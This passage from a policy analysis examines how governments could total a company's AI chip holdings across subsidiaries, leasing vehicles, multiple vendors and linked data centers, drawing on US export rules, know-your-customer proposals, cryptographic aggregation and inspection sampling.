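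Even a company's own staff may find it hard to divide its chips by use. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, largely because outsiders do not know how Google splits its chips between its AI lab, its other products and its cloud customers. Google knows more about the split, but it can move chips between uses within a quarter. The total it owns is steadier and easier to check, so there is good reason to keep that figure even if a government also collects totals by user.

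### The ultimate-parent test

BIS already has a way to connect a subsidiary with its ultimate parent. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to a buyer in any location if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

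For example, an American exporter might receive an order from a company in Malaysia. The exporter has to trace the buyer's chain of owners up to a company with no parent. If that company is headquartered in Shanghai, the exporter needs a license even if the chips will never enter China.

BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. In January 2025 it moved part of it into the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses for chip exports worldwide, and four months later it said it would not enforce the new rule. Exporters then asked whether the parent test had also lapsed, and BIS answered in its May guidance that it had not. BIS added that "bona fide operators" of data centers could keep using chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS did not define the phrase.

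The test does not add anything up, because an exporter may need a license for a single chip. To make it an aggregation rule, a government would have to group all companies with the same ultimate parent and compare their combined capacity with the threshold. The parent with two subsidiaries would then have to report, and so would a parent that owned its chips through ten shell companies. A government could also include foreign subsidiaries, which the 2024 proposed rule left out.

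### What the parent test misses

The parent test works best when one company owns all or most of another. A joint venture with two equal parents has no obvious ultimate parent, and the guidance gives no ownership percentage for deciding. A minority shareholder can also have a lot of influence. Musk leads both SpaceX and Tesla and, according to SpaceX, owns about 20 percent of Tesla. Tesla had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, by its own count. Neither company is the other's subsidiary, so a test that stops at the ultimate parent company would count their chips separately. A test that also considered individual owners might count them together, if owning a fifth of the shares and being chief executive amount to control.

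The law firm Crowell & Moring already advises exporters to look beyond a buyer's corporate parent to its "ultimate beneficial ownership", meaning the people or companies that ultimately own it. But this check still only traces ownership, and control can also come from a contract. Valor's vehicle belongs to its investors, so a parent test would not assign the vehicle's chips to SpaceX, even though PwC found that SpaceX's subsidiary controlled them.

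The test can also group chips used by unrelated companies. Broadcom (2026) announced that the financing platform behind Anthropic's leased chips would support several AI labs, including OpenAI. If one parent owned all the platform's vehicles, the test would combine competitors' chips into a single total for that parent. A rule could avoid both errors by first assigning leased chips to the company that decides what work they do, then adding the chips assigned to that company's affiliates.

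The May guidance covers chip exports, so it does not apply to rented capacity. The 2026 remote access rule later applied a parent test to some rentals. If a reporting threshold used a parent test, the four clouds would still be four separate groups, and their tenant's total would still be zero unless the reporting rule counted the compute a company uses.

Unrelated customers can also act together. Four start-ups with no common shareholder might each rent 30,000 H100s and agree to train one model that all of them could use. BIS's broad definition of "company" might cover them as a group, because they could be an "organized group of persons", especially if they formed a partnership under US law to run the project. A clearer rule would require companies to add their capacity together whenever they agree to use it for the same model. Officials would still need evidence of the agreement, which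 ownership records would not provide.

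## Buying from several vendors: who can see the total

Once a rule specifies whose chips to add together, someone has to collect the numbers. If the company with 110,000 H100s does not report its total, a government can find it only by combining records from the three vendors, which compete with each other and prefer to keep those records private.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic buy

OpenAI (2026) named its suppliers when it announced a funding round on March 31. It rents cloud computing from Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google. It uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, and is developing its own with Broadcom. Fifteen months earlier, it had relied on what it called "a small number of core providers".

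Anthropic buys in much the same way. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists agreements with SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the data center company Fluidstack. In July, AMD (2026) announced that it would supply Anthropic too.

The table shows some of the two companies' contracts since October 2025. The sizes and dates come mainly from the companies' announcements, including OpenAI's on Broadcom (2025) and Anthropic's on Google (2026). The other details come from Washington Technology's *OpenAI, AMD announce 6 gigawatt partnership* (2025), Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026), Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026), and Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) and *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

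| Customer | Supplier | Announced | Size | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AMD | October 2025 | 6 GW | AMD, from the second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | October 2025 | 10 GW by the end of 2029 | OpenAI's own design |
| OpenAI | Cerebras | January 2026 | 750 MW through 2028 | Cerebras |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | November 2026 | 457 MW for six years | AMD |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | April 2026 | 5 GW, from 2027 | Google TPUs |
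| Anthropic | Amazon | April 2026 | up to 5 GW | Amazon Trainium |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | May 2026 | over 300 MW | over 220,000 Nvidia chips |
| Anthropic | AMD | July 2026 | up to 2 GW | AMD, from the first half of 2027 |

Splitting these contracts among vendors hides little, because each one is large enough that the supplier could tell it was dealing with a very large customer. Even TensorWave's 457 megawatts would power roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents at the efficiency of the newest chips in Colossus 2, five times the American threshold of 10^20 OP/s. It is easier to miss that a smaller company has crossed a threshold when it buys the same way, with 20,000 or 30,000 chips from each vendor.

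### Why announcements do not add up to a total

Adding up press releases could overstate the total, because some announced contracts may cover the same chips. TensorWave describes its 457-megawatt deal as about 8 percent of OpenAI's 6-gigawatt AMD program, but Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) notes that the companies have not disclosed whether the deal counts toward the 6 gigawatts. In *AMD* (2026), Morningstar suspects a similar overlap between AMD's contract with Microsoft and its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic.

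Other purchases go unannounced. According to Tom's Hardware, nobody had officially confirmed until July 2026 that Anthropic used AMD chips, although the company was already running models on them.

Even dollar totals for the same buyer vary. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which tracks signed compute contracts, puts Anthropic's total at $671.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. The two figures count different things, and converting either into a number of chips requires knowing the prices. OpenAI has no public filing to compare.

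Even companies that have to publish accounts leave some of their business relationships out. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts filed in 2026. Of 18 relationships, both sides named only four. Eight appeared only in Anthropic's prospectus, four only in the other company's filings and two in neither. Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion, was not in the prospectus. An official relying on existing filings would miss a lot. Securities law does not require a company to list every supplier, so a compulsory report on compute could be more complete.

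### What each vendor knows

Suppose a developer rents 30,000 chips from a cloud company. Four kinds of vendor may have handled them or the building they are in.

The chip designer knows which chips it sold, how many, and to whom. The buyer is often a server maker or a cloud company, so the designer may not know who uses the chips. Before a direct deal in 2025, OpenAI got its Nvidia hardware only through clouds, according to *OpenAI's Infrastructure Push*, a post on a software vendor's blog. A designer can follow its chips further when it has a reason to. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. The warrant takes effect in stages as OpenAI deploys more AMD hardware, so AMD needs to know how much OpenAI has deployed.

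The server maker or reseller knows the serial numbers, the delivery address and the name on the invoice, though that name may belong to a financing vehicle. A seller that also supplies the switches can estimate how many machines the buyer plans to connect.

Cloud companies know the most about the user. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), a proposal for customer checks, describes the records they hold. They bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate how many operations a customer's machines could have performed. They also know how the chips are networked, because large customers specify that in their orders. They usually cannot see a customer's code or data, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to do so.

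The data-center landlord knows the building's power supply and cooling, and roughly when the tenant started using them, but may not know which chips are inside. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that in August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SoftBank's energy company. The landlord of a campus that size could tell that its tenant was far above any threshold, but not by how much.

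One company can have several of these roles. Google and Amazon design chips and rent them out, and Cerebras will host the machines it supplies to OpenAI. Such a company has a fuller record of what it provides, but it still does not know what the customer bought elsewhere. It may also not know whether the customer will connect those machines to another vendor's, which can determine whether they all count as one cluster.

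The customer does know the total. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic has built a "proprietary orchestration layer", its prospectus's term for software that assigns work to different chips at different clouds. A company can't run such software without a current list of its capacity.

### Why vendors cannot simply compare notes

Large purchase contracts normally require both sides to keep the terms secret, which matters to customers because their suppliers often compete with them. According to Forlini, Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its compute needs and use it against Anthropic. Each of the three already knows its own contract and would learn about the other two if they shared information.

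Competition law is a second obstacle. If Amazon knew how much compute Anthropic rented from Google, and when that contract ended, it could use this to price its next offer. Cloud companies that regularly shared such figures could use them to divide up customers or keep prices high. Egan and Heim recognize that US antitrust law may restrict the exchange, and ask the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance. They are somewhat encouraged by the two agencies' statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The comparison is limited, because a threat report describes an attacker, while this exchange would reveal how much a customer buys.

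Egan and Heim also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find which customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists. That would show that three vendors share a customer, but not how many chips the customer has. A related method, secret sharing, can produce the sum. If vendors A, B and C have sold a customer 40,000, 40,000 and 30,000 chips, it would give a total of 110,000.

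1. Each vendor splits its figure into three random pieces that add up to it. The arithmetic wraps around at one million, like a six-digit odometer, so a piece on its own gives nothing away.
2. Each vendor keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result.
4. The three results add up to the customer's total.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
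|---|---|---|---|
| A's 40,000 | 512,000 | 731,000 | 797,000 |
| B's 40,000 | 118,000 | 604,000 | 318,000 |
| C's 30,000 | 945,000 | 87,000 | 998,000 |
| Announced (last six digits) | 575,000 | 422,000 | 113,000 |

The bottom row adds up to 1,110,000, or 110,000 after wrapping around. No vendor has seen another's sales figure, but C can subtract its own 30,000 and learn that its rivals sold 80,000 between them. With only two vendors, each would learn the other's figure. More elaborate versions reveal only whether the total exceeds the threshold, which would be better here. Every version requires the vendors to agree first that they have the same customer, which is hard if the customer buys through subsidiaries with different names. Every vendor must also take part and enter honest figures.

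### What happens if each vendor reports only large sales

A simpler rule would have each vendor report any customer that buys or rents more than a set number of chips from it, called t here. A customer with n vendors could take t chips from each without appearing in any report, so it could hold up to n × t. To guarantee at least one report on every customer above a threshold T, lawmakers need

n × t ≤ T, or t ≤ T / n.

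For a threshold of 100,000 chips and five vendors, t can be at most 20,000.

Egan and Heim propose that cloud providers set warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that they notice customers before those customers cross it. Their threshold is measured in operations performed over time, but the arithmetic is the same for chips. The last column of the table shows how well a 50 percent warning works when each vendor watches only its own sales.

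| Vendors | Highest t that guarantees a report | Most a customer can hold unreported if t is 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 33,333 | 150,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 500,000 |

A warning at half the threshold is enough for a customer with two vendors but not for one with three, and the customer chooses the number of vendors, n. The five clouds that OpenAI named in March did not include TensorWave, so a limit designed for five vendors would have been too high by November. With six vendors, the limit t would have to fall to 16,666.

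Vendors' reports can also add up to less than a customer's total. If t were 33,333, the company with 110,000 chips would appear in two reports of 40,000, while its order for 30,000 would go unreported. An official who added up the reports would get 80,000 and conclude that the company was below the threshold. In general, once one vendor has reported a customer, the other vendors' unreported sales can come to (n − 1) × t, which is 80,000 chips for five vendors and a t of 20,000. To keep the gap below 10,000 with five vendors, t would have to be 2,500, or about 312 eight-chip servers.

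The number of extra customers a lower t would bring in is disputed. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, because so few companies develop frontier models. If so, a t of 20,000 would add little paperwork. But they wrote in 2023 about a threshold for training runs, and chips now go to many more companies and uses. At the price Epoch AI estimates for the first chips in Colossus, 20,000 H100s cost about $1.1 billion and 2,500 cost about $130 million. Many companies, universities and government agencies that will never come near 100,000 chips can afford 2,500.

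### Four designs for finding the total

A government could get the total from the customer, the vendors or the chips themselves. The table compares four designs.

| Design | What it catches | Who does the work | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer adds up its capacity and reports | Honest customers, however many vendors they have | Customers above the threshold | The government learns the total |
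| Each vendor obtains a signed statement of the customer's total | The same customers, and it leaves evidence of false answers | Large buyers and all their vendors | Each vendor learns the total, or only which side of the threshold it is on |
| Vendors report to a government office that matches records | Undeclared totals, except for sales below t | All vendors, and the office | The government learns of every sale above t |
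| Owners register chips by serial number | Undeclared totals, including resold chips | Everyone who makes, sells or scraps a chip | The government learns who holds each chip |

The 2024 proposed rule used the first design. It is the cheapest and works for any number of vendors, but an official who suspects an omission has nothing to check the report against.

Before a large sale, the vendor would ask the customer to sign a statement saying whether the order would take it and its affiliates above the threshold. This would give the official a record to check, and a customer that wanted to hide its total would have to lie in writing to several companies. If the vendor needs only a yes or no, it learns little about its competitors' sales. The main weakness is timing, because the company with 110,000 chips could truthfully answer no to its first two vendors and yes only to the third. The statement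 must therefore cover planned purchases, or the customer must correct it when its plans change.

In the third design, a government office adds up the vendors' figures, so vendors never see each other's data and the antitrust problem mostly disappears. Each vendor would report the buyer's legal name and ultimate parent, the chip model and number, the dates and the site. The office would group the records by parent and total them, much as some states combine pharmacies' sales of restricted medicines in a shared log. The combined records would also reveal the industry's investment plans in detail, information that competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to have.

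Customer checks can also be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime, including customer checks. They expect the cost to be much lower for compute, because a few well-resourced vendors would check a few very large customers. That is plausible for a high threshold, but less so if t falls to 2,500 chips.

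A registry of chip serial numbers would give the most complete count. The manufacturer would enter each chip when it left the factory, and each later owner would record its sale, its move to another site or its destruction. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) discusses an international registry of this kind. The registry would show all 110,000 of the company's chips, however many vendors supplied them and even if some were second-hand. But it would start with a large gap, because companies already hold unregistered chips equivalent to millions of H100s. It would record who owns each chip, but not who rents it or what it is connected to, unless owners had to report that too.

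It is probably most practical to combine two of these arrangements. The customer would report its total with a breakdown by vendor, and vendors would separately report sales above a moderate t, such as 20,000. If the company declared only its two orders for 40,000 chips, the third vendor's report of 30,000 would expose the omission. The company could still leave out orders below 20,000, but it would have to make a false declaration, and any vendor that filled those orders might mention the sale to an investigator.

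### How to count one chip once

When vendors report, the total can also come out too high. In the earlier example of 30,000 rented chips, the designer reports selling them to a server maker, the server maker reports selling them to a cloud provider, and the cloud provider reports renting them to the developer. An official who added the three reports would count 90,000 chips.

If the reports include serial numbers, the official can merge the three lists and delete the repeats. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of serial numbers in the reports, the correct total is the size of their union, |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ S₃|, which is 30,000 no matter how many companies handled each chip.

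Without serial numbers, the official can subtract what each company sold from what it made or bought. The designer made 30,000 chips and sold 30,000, so it holds none. The server maker also holds none, because it sold everything it bought. The cloud company bought 30,000 and sold none, so it owns 30,000. The official records the rental in the separate count of users, where the developer has 30,000 of these chips and the cloud company has none.

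Subtraction gives the wrong total if one report is missing. If the server maker did not file, it would still seem to hold the 30,000 chips it bought from the designer, while the cloud's report would add another 30,000 from an unknown source. The official would count 60,000 chips. Merging serial numbers would still give the correct 30,000, so a rule that relies on vendors' reports should require serial numbers even if there is no full registry.

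The reports should also name the final customer when the vendor knows who it is. Otherwise, the AMD chips that TensorWave runs for OpenAI might appear under AMD's customer in one report and under TensorWave's customer, OpenAI, in another. An official without serial numbers could not tell whether to add the 457 megawatts to the 6 gigawatts.

### Proposals for customer checks

Most published proposals have cloud companies do the checking. Egan and Heim base their scheme on know-your-customer rules in banking, which require banks to verify who their clients are. Each cloud company tracks how much compute its customers use. Egan and Heim would initially set the threshold at the amount used to train a model like GPT-4. If a customer reaches it, the cloud company verifies the customer and the people who own or control it. A customer that has not completed the checks by then loses access. The cloud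 company also reports to the government any customer that matches a high-risk profile.

Egan and Heim are unusually explicit about customers with several providers. They warn that a developer could divide a large project into parts below the threshold, and they would make each cloud provider responsible for detecting a customer that poses as several. For purchases spread across providers, they rely on information sharing, supported by the antitrust guidance and cryptographic methods already described. They also suggest extending the scheme to hardware sellers and to companies that use their own chips. This would close a serious gap, because a cloud provider cannot see the chips its customer has bought. The United States has not adopted the scheme.

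*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for a compute provider: securing models and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. Each role depends mainly on what a provider can see of its own customers, so if a developer rents from four providers, someone would still have to combine the providers' records. These roles remain a policy proposal.

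BIS came closest to a binding rule in January 2024, when it proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, and each company would have reported only its own transactions, with no provision for adding them up across companies. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the model reports, but the customer checks are based on an earlier order from January 2021.

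Feldgoise and Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, advised BIS to go ahead with that proposal's customer identification requirement but to delay the reports on AI models until allied countries had similar rules. Otherwise, they argued, developers might move to foreign clouds. They did not propose a total across providers in the summary of their comments, but their objection also applies to one. If a developer rents from three American clouds and one abroad, a US rule may cover only the American clouds, and the developer can expand at the foreign one.

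Lawmakers have also proposed duties for sellers and landlords:

- Rep. Jackson's bill of July 2023 would have barred support for remote use of export-controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. It concerned who the customer was, so the size of a customer's total did not matter. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.
- Senator Romney's bill of December 2024, which lapsed at the same time, had customer checks for chip sellers and clouds but did not add up purchases from different vendors.
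- California's SB 1047 would have made the operator of a large cluster identify any customer whose use of it was enough to train a model covered by the bill. Each operator would have assessed its own customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.
- The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report diverted chips. This could support a registry of exported chips, but it would not total an American customer's purchases. It does not appear to have become law.

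Information sharing between providers, which Egan and Heim proposed, therefore remains the main published solution for tracking a customer who uses several clouds, and none of these bills would have created it. The bills were mostly meant to stop American vendors from unknowingly serving hostile foreign customers, and each vendor can do that on its own by checking names.

### Checking a declared total

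A government can also compare the customer's figure with physical evidence. Suppose the company with 110,000 H100s keeps them all at one site and declares only 98,000, which is 3 percent below the threshold.

An electricity meter would probably not reveal the difference. At the power per chip that Epoch AI estimates for the first 100,000 in Colossus, 98,000 H100s would need about 136 megawatts for computing and 110,000 would need about 153. That 12 percent gap is smaller than the normal variation in how much of their capacity large AI data centers use. An official who did not know the chip models could make a larger error, of more than half, because the GB300s in Colossus 2 provide about 1.6 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as those H100s. Power records are better for finding a site that the owner has not declared.

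Satellite images have similar limits. Given the margin of error in Epoch AI's power estimates, images could cast doubt on a declaration of 50,000 chips at this site, but not on one of 98,000. They also can't show that a company has replaced old chips with faster ones inside an existing building, unless the company also changes the cooling equipment.

An inspection is much more precise, and inspectors do not have to count every chip. If the company left 1,500 of its 13,750 servers off its list, the undeclared share is about 11 percent. Inspectors who chose k servers at random and compared their serial numbers with the list would find no discrepancy with probability

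(1 − 0.109)^k.

If inspectors can enter every room and choose the servers themselves, a sample of 30 servers has about a 97 percent chance of exposing the omission. They could also look at the switches and cables, which would help them decide whether two halls are one cluster.

All three checks work on buildings, so they reveal little about a tenant that rents 30,000 chips from each of four clouds. The clouds' billing records would show its use, but an official has to know which clouds to ask. The tenant's accounts could supply the missing names. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, and that it pays only as the clouds deliver the capacity. Rent is often the only financial trace, since a developer may buy very little equipment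 itself. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. An auditor who found regular payments to a fifth cloud that was missing from the tenant's declaration would know to check that cloud's records.

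## Aggregation rules in US export control

US export controls already include aggregation rules for AI chips. These rules determine when a seller needs a license, meaning permission from BIS to send a controlled item abroad. They do not require general reports on clusters, and they do not cover chips for data centers in the United States. But the need for a license can depend on the total computing capacity of a buyer, a country or a data center, which someone has to work out from many separate shipments.

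A license requirement is stronger than a reporting duty because the seller needs approval before it ships. But usually the seller must apply for the license, while the buyer abroad knows the total amount of compute. Since January 2025, BIS has issued three rules that handle this problem in different ways.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency. The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any buyer in any country. BIS wanted the large clusters that train leading models to be built only where there was little risk of the chips or models reaching countries such as China. It planned to judge license applications partly by the amount of computing power involved, so the rule set several limits on that amount.

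| Limit | Amount | Whose total | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume allowance | 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) | One final recipient | Each calendar year |
| Country limit | 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) | All buyers in a country that needed individual licenses | 2025 through 2027 |
| National company limit | About 5.1 billion TPP (about 320,000 H100s) | One approved company in one country | Cumulative to the end of 2027 |
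| Worldwide company limit | 25 percent of the company's AI computing capacity outside the US and close allies, and 7 percent in any one such country | One approved company, worldwide | Continuing |

The low-volume allowance let small buyers receive chips without a license. The limit applied to each recipient's total, so three exporters could not each ship a full allowance to the same company. If each sent 600 H100s in one year, the recipient would receive 28.5 million TPP and exceed the limit, although each order was only about 35 percent of it. An exporter's own records would not show the other orders, so it would have had to rely on what the recipient told it.

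The allowance reset each calendar year, so a recipient could take 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 in January. Growth over many years mattered less because the allowance was so small. A recipient that used all of it every year would have needed about 60 years to accumulate 1.6 billion TPP, the equivalent of the American cluster threshold at 16-bit precision. However, sixty recipients could have done so in one year, and a limit per recipient does not by itself count a company's subsidiaries together. BIS cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

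BIS could track the total for the country limit, because it had to approve each of these sales. Vendors did not need to know about each other. But the total combined unrelated buyers, so a university and a cloud company in the same country would have drawn on the same 50,000 chips. Low-volume purchases did not count toward the limit, so thirty recipients using their full allowances could have brought in 807 million TPP in a year, slightly more than the country's limit for three years.

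The worldwide company limit came closest to measuring a stock of compute. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed at most 70,000 of them in any one country outside the allied group. To place 80,000 there, it would have needed a worldwide total of about 1.14 million. The company therefore had to know its total holdings across all vendors.

The rule also had an exception for exports to 18 close allies and partners, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. For certain transactions, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside this group, even by renting out access to them. If the shipment's cumulative TPP was above 253 million (about 16,000 H100s), BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export. In the summary, that total covers the chips "intended for the shipment". A buyer that ordered 15,000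 H100s from each of three exporters might therefore have received 45,000 without BIS seeing any certificate in advance.

None of these limits was tested in practice. Exporters were supposed to comply from May 15, 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### The 50 percent limit on chips for China

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began case-by-case review of license applications to export some chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau, which it had previously presumed it would deny. BIS now requires evidence that the combined total processing performance (TPP) of a product's exports to China or Macau will be no more than half the combined TPP of that product's shipments to American customers for use in the United States. The American total covers shipments from the product's first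 commercial shipment in the country to the date of the license application.

Suppose a manufacturer has shipped 400,000 chips of one model to American customers since launch. China and Macau can receive up to half that number, or 200,000. If 150,000 have already gone there, a new application can cover at most 50,000. Once American shipments reach 600,000, the limit rises to 300,000. Counting TPP gives the same answer as counting chips, because every chip of the model normally has the same rating. The answers would differ only if the manufacturer changed the specifications after launch. The applicant has to explain any such change.

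Unlike the Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance, this total never resets, so an exporter gains nothing by timing shipments around the new year. The total is also meant to cover shipments by all exporters. The regulation does not limit the count to the applicant's own sales, and BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "aggregate shipments of the product".

The applicant has to supply the evidence, which is easy for a chip designer that sells directly. A distributor knows only its own sales and would need the designer's figures. Two distributors could also apply at the same time, each relying on the same remaining allowance of 50,000 chips, and only BIS would see both applications. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what applicants certify. It expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year, few enough for one official to track in a spreadsheet.

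The limit does not restrict the size of a cluster. One Chinese customer could buy all 200,000 chips in the example and connect them. If they were H200s, which have the same rated speed as H100s, the cluster would have about 2 × 10^20 OP/s, twice the American reporting threshold. The customer could also buy a second model from another manufacturer, because each product has its own limit.

In these applications, the exporter must list any remote users the buyer intends to serve who are from China, Macau, Russia, Iran or four other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The rule requires only a list, so BIS would not necessarily learn how much computing power each user rents.

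### Why BIS added a rule on remote access

A supplier already needed a license to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, but a local data center could rent the same chips to that subsidiary without one. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's summary, traces this difference to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

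The 2026 remote access rule, which took effect on November 19, narrows this gap. It adds section 744.24 to the export regulations and controls the chips according to how a data center will use them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes it as a logical extension of the existing controls on sales to these companies.

A seller needs a license if it has "knowledge" that chips will be used in a data center that supplies more than 12 million aggregate TPP to covered customers. Here, "covered customers" means companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The data center can be anywhere in the world. BIS decides applications case by case.

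A separate part of the rule requires a license for any quantity of advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these five countries unusually high. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt, provided the exporter reports the sales. BIS will therefore have a record of every vendor's lawful shipments to these countries and could total them by buyer.

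### How small 12 million TPP is

The table shows how many chips it takes to exceed the limit, using the highest TPP for each chip, as BIS instructs.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 301 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

Rubin chips come in racks of 72, so a data center crosses the new limit when it rents its second rack to a covered customer. The American reporting threshold of 10^20 OP/s, or 1.6 billion TPP, is about 133 times higher. Even the Diffusion Rule's allowance for small buyers was more than twice the new limit.

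A cluster of 758 H100s is too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. At 40 percent of its rated speed, it would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But BIS also wants to control the running of advanced models, which takes far fewer chips than training them, and it is concerned about the use of these models in weapons development and cyberattacks.

The low limit also makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting a rental. The developer in an earlier example rented 30,000 H100s from each of four clouds and stayed below the American reporting threshold at every one. If that developer were a covered customer, each cloud would be supplying 475 million TPP, about 40 times the limit, so a cloud could tell that it was over the limit without knowing about the other three. To rent 100,000 H100s without exceeding the limit at any data center, the developer would need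 at least 133 data centers that were not linked to each other.

### Linked data centers

The 12 million TPP can be at a single data center or spread over several linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if their network lets them pool resources, share work and copy data to one another as "a unified whole". The connections can include "digital links". The test sets no minimum network speed.

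Suppose an operator has two sites in Norway and rents out 500 H100s at each to the same Chinese company. Each site supplies 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit if the sites are counted separately. But if the operator's software sends each job to whichever site has free chips, and keeps copies of the customer's data at both, the sites are counted together and their total of 15.8 million TPP exceeds the limit.

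Less complete connections are harder to classify. Two sites might copy data to each other for backup but never share a job, or they might train one model together while each keeps its own part of the data. Morrison Foerster describes linked sites as sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data, so a strict reader could conclude that sites which do only one or two of these are separate. That reading would exclude some sites that jointly train models, even though this is the work that most clearly depends on a large cluster. The phrase "a unified whole" supports a broader reading, in which linked sites typically do all three but don't have to.

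Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether their whole network could count as one, and to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest. If each site is below the limit, disconnecting them could remove the need for a license, but the operator could no longer move work to idle chips at other sites.

### Several customers at one site

Suppose a data center rents 400 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese start-ups. Each start-up has access to 6.3 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they have 19 million. The data center exceeds the limit only if the limit applies to all covered customers combined rather than to each customer.

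BIS's explanation of the control uses both the singular and the plural. Its main description refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed countries, but its discussion of data centers that change their use of chips or already serve these customers refers to "companies". Wiley uses the singular and Morrison Foerster uses the plural. Neither wording is strong evidence, because legal drafters often use the singular to include the plural.

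Reading the limit as a combined total for all covered customers fits the purpose of the rule better. If the limit applied to each customer, a data center could serve a hundred Chinese start-ups with 400 H100s each and supply 633 million TPP without a license. One Chinese company could also rent up to the limit through each of two subsidiaries at the same site. The ultimate-parent test would identify both subsidiaries as covered customers, but would not by itself require adding their compute together.

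The argument for counting each customer separately is that three start-ups with 400 chips each cannot do what one company with 1,200 can, unless they cooperate. Separate counting would also spare data centers from needing a license because of customers who each rent very little. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator will probably add its customers' chips together, since getting an unnecessary license would do it less harm than an export violation.

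### One customer at several unrelated sites

A covered customer can also split its rentals among several operators. If it rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, each operator supplies 11.1 million TPP, just below the limit. The customer then has 3,500 chips and 55.4 million TPP in total, more than four and a half times the limit.

As BIS and the law firms describe the rule, it adds these rentals together only if the sites are linked. Morrison Foerster's description of linked data centers does not require them to have the same owner, so the customer could arguably link them itself, for example by running software that moves jobs among all five sites and keeps copies of its data at each. The "digital links" in the definition could cover this arrangement.

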